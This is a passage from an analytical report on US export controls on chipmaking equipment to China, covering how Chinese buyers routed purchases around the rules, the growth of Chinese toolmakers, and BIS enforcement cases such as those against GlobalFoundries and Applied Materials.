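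ASML's orders are better evidence that chipmakers bought equipment in response to the rules. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of three of ASML's most capable immersion scanners. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. At that time any Chinese plant except certain advanced ones could buy the older machine. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

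By October 2025, the industry's sales to China had begun to fall, partly because of new regulations, according to Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's US unit (Reuters, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, 2025). SEMI's total for the year, however, hardly changed. Either the foreign toolmakers' sales recovered late in the year, or other suppliers, including Chinese ones, made up the difference.

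### Buying through companies that BIS has not listed

Lam Research's sales show how demand can move to companies not yet under restrictions. Between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all Chinese companies restricted by February 2025, including those restricted only after buying, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that Lam "may have" redirected sales to substitutes for its restricted customers. The committee's percentages imply that the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from buyers not yet under restrictions rose from about 10 percent to 52 percent.

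Sales data alone cannot show that the new buyers were acting for the old ones. A new plant buys most of its machines around the time it opens, so a wave of new plants would produce the same pattern. Ownership records give the committee a stronger case. A subsidiary of Shenzhen's state asset agency owns PXW, a chipmaker in Huawei's network that BIS listed in December 2022. The same subsidiary owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which were both among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers by the time BIS listed them in December 2024.

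BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 to close part of this gap. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company did not automatically need the same licences as its parent. Under the rule, a company needs them if listed parties together own 50 percent or more of it. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* gives the example of two listed companies that own 35 percent and 15 percent of a third company, which is therefore restricted. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too, even though the two listed companies' combined economic stake in it is 25 percent.

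An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much. If it cannot, it needs a licence to ship. A minority stake or shared executives are a red flag but do not automatically trigger the rule.

The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but not to its unlisted parent. It also does not cover a company that a listed party controls without owning half of it. PXW's listing would not have extended to SwaySure, because neither owns the other. BIS would have had to list their common owner or each company separately. The committee wants restrictions to apply automatically to any affiliate of a listed Chinese chip plant, with an ownership threshold below 50 percent.

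The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS extended the suspension to January 2027 without giving a policy reason. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that an extension was coming and cited talks on a broader agreement. Until the rule returns, a US exporter can still break the law by selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent, but the exporter has to detect the front itself.

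### Buying from countries with looser controls

In 2024 the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time of sale. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion, Tokyo Electron for $1.23 billion and the three US companies together for $786 million. From 2022 to 2024, the US companies' sales to such customers fell 56 percent, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. The Dutch and Japanese governments have not matched the US Entity List, and BIS's own rules exempt most shipments from both countries.

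Two features of the data make the comparison less clear. First, the House Select Committee on the CCP counts companies on two other US lists as "restricted", one that limits investment and one that names companies tied to China's military. Neither list bans exports by itself. Second, ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which none of the three US companies makes, so most of its sales did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition, so its sales are better evidence that buyers switched suppliers.

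Early data for 2025 suggested that ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the decline would last.

Chipmaking tools from US companies also reach China through other countries. Chinese customs recorded only $2 billion of direct shipments of US-origin tools in 2025, down more than 34 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. The committee's figures imply that Lam alone earned about $6.3 billion from China in its 2024 financial year. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, drawing on a Nikkei Asia analysis, links the difference to shipments through Southeast Asia. It also puts China's tool imports from 2020 to 2025 at more than $42 billion from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands.

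US toolmakers have factories abroad, and many of the machines they ship from there to China need no licence, so the gap does not measure smuggling. Some companies went further and assumed that assembling a machine abroad took it outside US law. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by Payne and Sivakumar, describes how BIS rejected that argument in its case against Applied Materials.

### Buying parts and servicing

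A chip plant needs spare parts and technical help for as long as its machines run. Americans need a licence to service machines at advanced Chinese plants, but no allied government has imposed a comparable ban on all servicing for restricted companies. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading in 2025.

In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for several US licences to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that US lawmakers link to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications when the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed them. The committee took them as a sign that ASML was trying to meet these customers' full maintenance needs. They also show that ASML asked for permission where it thought US law applied, but it can ship most parts from the Netherlands without asking BIS.

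BIS approved many sales to the foundry SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. When it listed SMIC in December 2020, BIS said it would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would review other applications case by case. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates from January 2021 to December 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. BIS approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five. The committee thought the approved machines were very unlikely to be advanced ones, but its data did not identify them.

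Components are a separate gap in the controls, because Chinese toolmakers can use them to build machines that they cannot import. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. Even ASML relies on one company, Germany's Carl Zeiss SMT, for its most important optics, and has told investors that it would have to stop production if it lost that supply for long. Chinese lithography companies lack optics of this quality and have looked for less efficient alternatives.

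The committee asked BIS to consult the industry on which components matter most and then restrict them, with yearly updates. The administration's subsystem controls were still at the planning stage in June 2026, according to SEMI's presentation to the ESD Alliance.

### Getting finer features from permitted machines

The NXT:1980i is useful for advanced chips because plants can use it for multipatterning. If a scanner's smallest feature is 40 nanometres wide, the closest lines it can print in one exposure are about 80 nanometres apart from centre to centre. A second exposure can place another set of lines in the gaps, which reduces the spacing to 40 nanometres, and four exposures could reduce it to 20.

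Each extra exposure takes scanner time and adds a chance of misalignment. A layer with four exposures uses roughly four times the scanner time of a layer with one. If each exposure succeeded on 95 percent of the dies, only about 81 percent would come through all four correctly.

With this method, Chinese plants can use the NXT:1980i to make chips at the 7-nanometre node, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The three newer models that China bought before the Dutch restrictions can reach 5 nanometres and in some cases 3. But ASML told the committee that chips at 3 to 5 nanometres would also require advanced deposition and etching machines, and that the resulting yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable". The two positions are compatible, because a state that wants a domestic supply of AI chips may accept costs that a commercial chipmaker would not.

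The same scanner is a normal purchase for a plant that makes 28-nanometre chips. Chinese buyers said their machines were for older chips. The committee suggested that some could be going to advanced production, but it did not trace any to such use. The same problem applies to the many etching, deposition and cleaning machines that BIS restricts only by buyer. Once such a machine is in China, whether the control works depends on where the owner uses it.

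The committee proposes requiring a licence for every machine in China that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced plants use. Toolmakers could hardly design around such a rule. But it would also cut off many plants that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, something BIS has deliberately avoided doing.

### Know-how that has already left

Tongfu Microelectronics obtained the rights to AMD's packaging technology in 2016, so it did not have to work around the packaging controls to get it. When AMD sold control of its plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, it licensed the technology it used there to the joint ventures that run them. AMD left the agreement out of the exhibits to its US securities filing. Wilcox found the terms in Tongfu's December 2016 reply to the Chinese securities regulator.

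The licence is permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free, and it continues after the other agreements end, even if AMD sells its remaining 15 percent stake. AMD can use the technology or license it elsewhere, but the joint ventures cannot transfer their licence. They may use it only for business at the Suzhou and Penang plants, though they may serve any customer there.

Item controls are hard to apply to this arrangement because the two plants already have the know-how and can use it for a new customer without another export or transfer. Wilcox found no US rule that restricts how an unapproved packager uses technology it licensed years earlier.

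However, the contract does not give Tongfu permission under export law. AMD would still need a licence to send the plants any newer technology that is controlled, and a foundry would still have to follow the due-diligence rule before sending them advanced dies. AMD can continue its own orders for chips below the performance thresholds because it is an approved designer.

It is not known whether Tongfu has used the licensed technology for Huawei. The 2016 filing lists HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, as an important Tongfu customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. The filing predates the US ban on foreign foundries supplying Huawei, so it is weak evidence of what Tongfu does now. Wilcox found no later public filing that documents the use of AMD's technology for any other customer. Tongfu has declined to answer investors who asked whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's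 Ascend AI processors.

The technology's age also limits what the licence can explain. The licence covers packaging processes that AMD used in 2016, years before TSMC packaged the MI300X with HBM on an interposer. Wilcox argues plausibly that the older processes are a foundation for this kind of packaging, but Tongfu would have had to develop or acquire the later steps separately. In 2022, the joint venture announced another site in Penang state, costing about $454 million. AMD's US filing refers to "existing facilities", so whether the licence covers the new site may depend on unpublished contract wording.

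BIS could put Tongfu on the Entity List, which would restrict its supply of US machines and materials, but its engineers would keep what they know. The listing would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Wilcox judges that no other packager could take on that volume for AMD's main processor lines.

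### How far have Chinese toolmakers come?

Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35 percent of the tools installed at chip plants in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent in 2024, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share by value was lower, at about 23 percent of what chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025, according to a Chinese research firm cited by 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures cover the same year's purchases, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average imported one. This is to be expected, because Chinese companies mostly supply the less expensive tools.

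Progress varies widely by type of machine. The table combines world shares from Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, with estimates of the Chinese market from the research firm Yole Group.

| Type of tool | Chinese companies' share of world sales, 2025 | Their share of sales in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing (chemical mechanical planarisation) | 12.6% | Over 30% |
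| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Over 30% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Over 30% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | Very low |

The two sets of figures are consistent because China buys a little over a third of the world's equipment. A Chinese toolmaker that sells only at home and has 30 percent of that market would have about 11 percent of world sales. Yole Group puts the domestic share at around 12 percent for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon, and for inspection and measurement tools. In 2025, Chinese companies gained the most in ion implanters, where their share of world sales rose 2.8 percentage points after five years of decline.

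Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* gives a much higher domestic share for lithography, about 18 percent. That can't be a share of spending if Tavenner's figure is right, because 0.2 percent of world sales would be well under 1 percent of the Chinese market. It may be a share of the number of machines, including the simple ones that packagers use. No Chinese company sells a commercially viable scanner for advanced chips, but the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a press report that SMIC was testing a prototype from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier.

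SiCarrier has the same state owner as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, so it can try out its machines in their plants. Cornerstone, another company in SiCarrier's group, began making chip chemicals in China in 2022, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Much less public data is available on how far such companies have replaced imported materials.

The growth has been rapid but not very profitable. The etching company AMEC's revenue in 2025 was more than five times its 2020 level, and the deposition company Piotech's was about 13 times. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but most of their gross margins did not improve. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei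 Asia that Chinese suppliers were undercutting one another to win orders at plants that foreign companies used to supply.

### Do the controls speed up the substitutes?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. A chip plant normally has little reason to risk a new supplier's machine when it can buy a proven one, but it has more reason to if it might lose access to the proven machine or its spare parts. American Affairs (2026) argues that the controls forced the industry to work with ministries and local governments on a shorter timetable, and that replacing foreign equipment is now Beijing's top industrial priority. According to Tom's Hardware, the government unofficially expects chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The memory maker YMTC has reportedly passed that level at its third plant in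 Wuhan.

The timing of adoption is consistent with this argument. Chinese toolmakers had about 6 percent of their home market in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023, according to figures cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, and later estimates are higher. Until 2024 they grew while foreign suppliers' sales to China also rose fast. In 2025 total spending was flat while the domestic share rose, so Chinese companies were probably taking sales from foreign ones.

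But adoption of Chinese tools does not closely match how strictly each type is controlled. The controls are tightest on lithography, where Chinese companies have made the least progress. They have gained more in etching, cleaning and deposition, where foreign companies could still sell many machines to unlisted Chinese plants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that Chinese companies gained world share in testers and advanced packaging tools from 2019 to 2024, although the United States left most of those tools uncontrolled. Adoption appears to depend more on how hard a machine is to copy than on how strictly governments control it.

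In 2025 Chinese companies lost world share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tool, according to Tavenner. Changes in the world market could explain some of that loss, so it doesn't necessarily show that substitution stalls without controls. Sales of test equipment grew by 55 percent that year because AI chips and HBM required more testing, while total equipment spending rose 90 percent in Taiwan and did not grow in China. A Chinese tester company could have increased its sales by 40 percent and still lost share.

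The controls' defenders answer that China would have pursued substitution anyway. In 2015, seven years before the broad US controls, a government roadmap set targets for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. China's main state chip fund raised about $52 billion in its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, and about $48 billion in a third in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use. China's substitution policy did predate the controls, but that does not explain why chip plants became more willing to buy domestic machines. Even before the controls, the government could pay toolmakers to develop products, but it had more trouble persuading chipmakers to rely on them.

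The committee partly accepts the critics' point about customers. It writes that when controls cover only a few machines, Chinese toolmakers can replace those while chip plants keep buying everything else from abroad. It proposes restricting nearly all equipment and many components at once. Chinese companies would then have to replace every type of machine at the same time, with fewer working plants in which to test them.

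That strategy would probably have been more effective in 2020, when Chinese companies supplied about 6 percent of their home market. It also depends on the Netherlands and Japan taking part, and their companies would lose far more sales than they have so far. If either government refused, the United States could try to apply its own law to that country's machines. Otherwise, Chinese plants would keep buying them.

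## What have enforcement cases shown?

Many of the workarounds described so far were legal, and outsiders cannot prove most of the others. Settlements with BIS are firmer evidence because the company usually admits the facts. BIS has settled one case with GlobalFoundries, over the foundry's shipments to a packager, and a far larger one with Applied Materials, over chipmaking machines. Both companies needed licences because BIS had restricted the recipient, even though the goods were not especially advanced. BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone yet under the due-diligence rule.

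### GlobalFoundries and the packager it did not screen

GlobalFoundries is a US foundry with plants in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In April 2019 it began making wafers for a Chinese customer that BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) identifies only as Company 1. In February 2020, the customer asked GlobalFoundries to send its wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packager. The request was normal, and BIS had not restricted SJ Semiconductor at the time.

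In December 2020 BIS added SJ Semiconductor to the Entity List because of its ties to the Chinese foundry SMIC. From then on, GlobalFoundries needed a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction. Between 16 February 2021 and 26 October 2022, GlobalFoundries sent it 74 unlicensed shipments containing 5,697 wafers worth $17,101,679.

GlobalFoundries' screening software missed 74 shipments to the packager SJ Semiconductor because of a data-entry error that staff had made before the packager was listed. The software compared two names in every transaction, the "sold to" party and the "ship to" party, with the US government's lists of restricted parties. Staff had entered Company 1 as the "ship to" party instead of SJ Semiconductor, whose name and address were in the address field, where the software did not pick them up.

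A second customer also used SJ Semiconductor, and staff had entered the packager correctly for its orders, so the software blocked those shipments after the listing. GlobalFoundries applied for a licence in June 2021, and BIS approved one that took effect on 30 August. For over a year, GlobalFoundries shipped to the same packager legally for one customer and illegally for another. According to the dates in BIS's schedule of violations, 61 of the 74 illegal shipments left after the licence took effect, and those 61 were worth about $14.8 million.

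GlobalFoundries reported the shipments to BIS in April and November 2023. On 1 November 2024 it agreed to pay $500,000, about 3 percent of the value of the wafers. BIS (2024) said it had reduced the penalty significantly because the company disclosed the violations, cooperated and fixed the problem. For each of the 74 shipments, BIS could have imposed $364,992 or twice the shipment's value, whichever was greater. The fixed sum was greater for 51 of them. The penalty was about 1 percent of the total maximum of about $48.5 million.

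The wafers were probably much less advanced than the AI processors that concern BIS. Export Compliance Daily's *GlobalFoundries Fined $500,000 After Disclosing Illegal Exports to Entity Listed Chinese Firm* quotes a spokesperson describing them as "legacy, mature node" products. Linklaters' *Due Diligence in China's Semiconductor Value Chain* notes that the case did not involve the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. The presumption in the due-diligence rule would not have covered mature-node wafers either, because it starts at the 16/14-nanometre node.

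The case is still useful evidence about customer checks because nobody deceived the foundry. The customer named its packager truthfully, and the packager used its real name. Under the due-diligence rule, a foundry collects more information about designers and packagers, but it still has to enter each name where its screening software will check it. GlobalFoundries also filed inaccurate export information with the government for each shipment, so officials searching those filings could have missed the packager too.

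### Applied Materials and assembly in South Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which change the electrical properties of silicon. SMIC, a major customer, bought 180 of the company's chipmaking tools for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* uses internal company documents to reconstruct how the company kept supplying SMIC after the restrictions began.

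Applied Materials built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to customers. An enclosure and a unit for automation and safety came from Singapore, and the parts were assembled at the customer's plant. In spring 2020 the company's trade-compliance group expected new restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began to discuss a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules and send them to a subsidiary in South Korea with the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary would finish and test the modules, then ship them to China.

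On 25 September 2020 BIS notified Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including implanters. The next day a manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December. The company applied for licences to keep shipping from Gloucester, but also sped up the Korean plan because it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while BIS decided. It stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

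Applied Materials sent its first dual-build shipment to SMIC in March 2021. By July 2022 it had sent 54 sets of implanter modules without a licence and attempted to send two more. BIS valued all 56 sets at $126,250,150.

The company's compliance staff believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the modules into foreign-made equipment, which would have qualified for the 25 percent allowance for controlled US content. They drew up a checklist that relied heavily on the hours of labour in South Korea. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block when a shipment met the checklist.

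BIS rejected this reasoning because substantial transformation is a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. It noted that production had begun in the United States in response to an order from SMIC, and that nearly all the remaining parts had also come from Gloucester, including those originally made abroad. Korean workers had added these parts to partly built American equipment, which BIS concluded did not make it a foreign-made item. The 25 percent allowance applies only to foreign-made items, so the company should not have made that calculation. Some modules were only stored in South Korea, with no work done on them there.

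The outcome was harder to predict than BIS's reasoning suggests. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), the EAR defines neither "US origin" nor "foreign made", and companies had widely used the customs test instead. BIS still has not said how much foreign content or processing would make an item foreign. A toolmaker that ships American kits abroad for assembly now knows it needs a licence, but one that combines American modules with many locally made parts has less guidance. Fenwick adds that BIS has since extended its jurisdiction to some foreign-made equipment going to SMIC, so proving foreign origin may no longer be enough.

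In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the equipment and the most the law allowed. It must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for two years. BIS suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports but can activate the ban if the company does not pay or complete the audits. According to BIS, the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

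The implanters were classified under 3B991, so Applied Materials needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List. The case therefore tested that list and the limits of US jurisdiction, but not the stricter controls on the most advanced machines.

### Other penalties

Several other companies have settled with BIS since mid-2025 over chips, chip-design tools or supplies for chip plants. Their penalties ranged from half to more than four times the value of the goods.

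| Company | Goods and recipient | Settled | Value | Civil penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Wafers to SJ Semiconductor | November 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Cadence | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | July 2025 | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% |
| Exyte | Plant instruments to SMIC | January 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
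| Applied Materials | Ion implanters to SMIC | February 2026 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Coastal | Cleaning brushes to SMIC | 2026 | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended | 425% |
| Bosch | Sensors and software to Huawei | June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36 million | 50% |

Penalties can exceed 200% of the value of the goods because the law allows a fixed sum for each violation. That sum had risen to $374,474 by 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Coastal committed 18 violations, so BIS could have imposed at least $6.7 million for brushes worth $400,088.

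Cadence's case is the closest of these to the deception TSMC faced. Its customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. According to Carlson's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the settlement depended on whether Cadence had "reason to know" this. BIS did not have to prove that everyone at the company knew. Cadence's lawyers eventually noticed the signs and worked to end sales to the center, but the company then exported to another entity connected with it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Cadence also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

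Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip plants, broke the rules when its Chinese subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other instruments to an SMIC plant in Beijing. BIS accepted in its *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* that the subsidiary had not realised that US law applied to a sale between a distributor and a customer within China. The instruments were EAR99 items, but even these needed a licence because of SMIC's listing.

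Coastal made a similar mistake, selling brushes for chip production to two SMIC companies from May 2021 to May 2024, mostly through distributors. It sometimes shipped them directly, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). KPMG (2026) reports that Coastal had no formal export-compliance programme and stopped the sales only after BIS told it about the licence requirement. Coastal will not have to pay the penalty if it commits no further violations for a year.

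Bosch's case depended on the foreign direct product rule. BIS (2026) announced that the company sold sensors and car software for phones to Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024. Two German subsidiaries made the products with US-derived tools and components, so the products needed US licences even though they came from Germany. Miller & Chevalier report that Bosch's small US export-control team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when BIS introduced it in 2020.

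BIS also collected $4.25 million from Alpha and Omega Semiconductor in June 2025 for sending Huawei about 1,650 power-management chips and related products, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. These were EAR99 items too. In all these cases, the company needed a licence because of who the buyer was, so none shows whether toolmakers and memory makers obey the controls on the most advanced machines or on HBM.

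### Why GlobalFoundries paid 3 percent and Applied Materials 200

GlobalFoundries made a clerical mistake involving mature chips and reported it. Applied Materials, with its senior leadership's support, changed its production process to keep supplying a customer that BIS had specifically warned it about. BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the law but still imposed the maximum penalty. In most settlements BIS asks for less, often much less, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

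Self-disclosure explains only part of the gap. Exyte and Bosch also reported themselves, but both paid about half the value of the goods. The machinery maker Andritz also paid exactly half in a 2025 case about exports to Russia, so BIS seems to treat half as a reference point. At Exyte's rate, GlobalFoundries would have paid about $9 million, or 18 times its actual penalty. Troutman Pepper Locke considers Exyte's penalty notable because the company had disclosed the sales, the items were all EAR99, and independent distributors had made the deliveries.

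The change of administration probably accounts for some of the rest. GlobalFoundries settled under President Biden, and the others settled under President Trump. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, a statement to Congress, BIS head Kessler (2026) called earlier penalties "anemic" and argued that many companies had treated them as a cost of doing business.

Higher penalties for companies that report their own violations could discourage reporting, which BIS depends on. Suppose a company finds an old violation that BIS would punish with the maximum penalty, twice the value of the goods, if it found out some other way. If self-reporting costs the company 3 percent of the value, reporting saves money on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 1.5 percent. If it costs 53 percent, as in Exyte's case, the chance of discovery has to be above about 26 percent. This calculation leaves out legal fees, reputation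 and the risk of prosecution. That risk matters a great deal to a large company, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch partly because it had come forward.

BIS officials want higher maximum penalties. David Peters, who leads the bureau's enforcement arm, told Congress that the current ones "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", as quoted in New Kerala's *US Warns of Tough Export Control Crackdown on Dual-Use Tech*. Whether he is right depends largely on the chance of getting caught. If a company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales, a penalty of two dollars per dollar of sales outweighs the expected profit once that chance exceeds 15 percent, while a penalty of 50 cents does so only above 60 percent.

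### Has BIS penalised anyone under the due-diligence rule?

BIS's annual report lists no case about the due-diligence rule among the administrative cases it concluded between October 2024 and September 2025. The later settlements with Exyte, Applied Materials, Coastal and Bosch all concern conduct that ended before the rule took effect in January 2025. Miller & Chevalier confirmed in mid-2026 that the rule remained in force, so a formal repeal does not explain the absence of cases.

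BIS's usual delays could explain the lack of a penalty under the due-diligence rule so far. The agency settled with Bosch 21 months after the last violation, with Coastal and GlobalFoundries after about two years, with Applied Materials after 43 months and with Exyte after nearly four years. If a foundry had broken the rule in its first month and then stopped, a similar delay would put the penalty between late 2026 and the end of 2028.

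Companies can also break the rules for a long time. Applied Materials settled more than five years after its first attempted shipment, and by then SMIC had received 54 sets of modules. A penalty may deter other companies, but it does not recover equipment that has already been delivered.

### How violations come to light

GlobalFoundries, Exyte and Bosch reported their own violations. Such reports are often detailed, since the company already has the invoices and emails that investigators would otherwise have to find. But a company can report only the violations it notices. GlobalFoundries made illegal shipments for 20 months despite having a compliance programme. Coastal had no formal programme, and its violations continued for three years until BIS contacted it.

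BIS also inspects buyers. In the 2025 financial year it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before it had approved a shipment. The other 1,786 were checks on goods that had already left. Such a check can establish whether a machine or server is where the buyer said it would be, but it is less useful for dies, which a packager may already have built into another company's processor.

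Officials can also stop goods in transit. BIS recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures that year, though these covered goods ranging from ammunition to aircraft parts. Advanced dies are hard to catch this way because a package with a false end user looks the same as a legal one.

Some of the most important discoveries have come from outside the government. TechInsights' teardown of Huawei's processor led to the investigation of TSMC, though no penalty has been announced. BIS also runs a hotline and a website for tips. Informants may start more cases than the public record shows, because BIS has good reasons to protect their identities.

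The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, shows how these methods can combine. According to a joint statement from the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department (2026), Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity through their own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. They asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and NVIDIA stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side, but the statement, issued 17 months later, announced no charges. The departments published the timeline after a week of intense public attention, and some lawmakers want to know whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed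 Case* (2026).

### BIS's staff and budget

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for the 2026 financial year. For 2027 the administration requested 669 positions and $301 million, and it wanted to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. BIS also asked for 38 more positions for engineers and other technical experts to support enforcement, for example by working out whether an item needed a licence.

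BIS as a whole had $235 million for 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026). Torres puts the enforcement share of that request at about $255 million, which is lower than Kessler's figure, perhaps because the two figures cover different activities. By either figure, enforcement spending would at least double.

Few officials are stationed abroad for the amount of checking they do. They carried out about 88 percent of end-use checks in 2025. If there were 25 of them that year, they averaged about 65 checks each, more than one a week, across every kind of controlled product. Few of them are likely to have the time or equipment to determine what a packaged processor contains.

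Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). The penalty on Applied Materials alone was about twice the enforcement unit's annual budget. But penalty income depends heavily on a few large cases. BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in the 2025 financial year, 88 percent of it on Cadence. The other 52 administrative actions brought in less than $13 million in total.

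This also makes the growth in penalties hard to interpret. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The joint statement on Megaspeed presents this as an eighteen-fold increase "over the Biden administration", but the comparison is with 2024 alone. That leaves out Seagate's $300 million settlement in 2023, which remains the largest penalty BIS has imposed, according to Supply Chain Dive.

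Larger penalties would not have prevented Exyte's and Coastal's mistakes, because neither company understood that it needed a licence. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. BIS answered 35,516 enquiries from exporters in the 2025 financial year, about 15 percent more than the year before, but a company that doesn't realise it might need a licence has no reason to enquire.

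### Smuggled servers

Prosecutors have been more active against people accused of smuggling finished AI chips and servers. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations. In the largest, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California business, in connection with more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). Courts have not yet tested these accusations.

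The Super Micro servers were allegedly worth about 20 times as much as the Applied Materials equipment. But in the server cases, the foundry and packager may have done nothing wrong, because the chips could have gone to an approved designer and then to an apparently legitimate buyer. Investigators relied on shipping and payment records and usually worked out the chips' route months or years later.

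### Why the number of cases says little

The number of cases could rise because more companies are breaking the rules, because BIS is catching more violators, or because more companies are checking their records and reporting what they find. If GlobalFoundries had never found its mistake, there would have been one fewer case, even though BIS's controls would have been no stronger.

The number of violations is equally unhelpful, because BIS counted each shipment as a violation. It charged GlobalFoundries with 74 violations that resulted from one data-entry error, and Applied Materials with 56 for a deliberate plan to supply equipment worth seven times as much as GlobalFoundries' shipments.

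Almost all the chip cases that BIS concluded in early 2026 involved SMIC, according to Kharon. SMIC is an obvious priority, but the cases don't show whether other Chinese chipmakers received fewer illegal shipments or just got less scrutiny. BIS also handles many suspected violations less publicly. It sent 455 warning letters in the 2025 financial year and completed 53 administrative actions, many of them about guns or Russian airlines.

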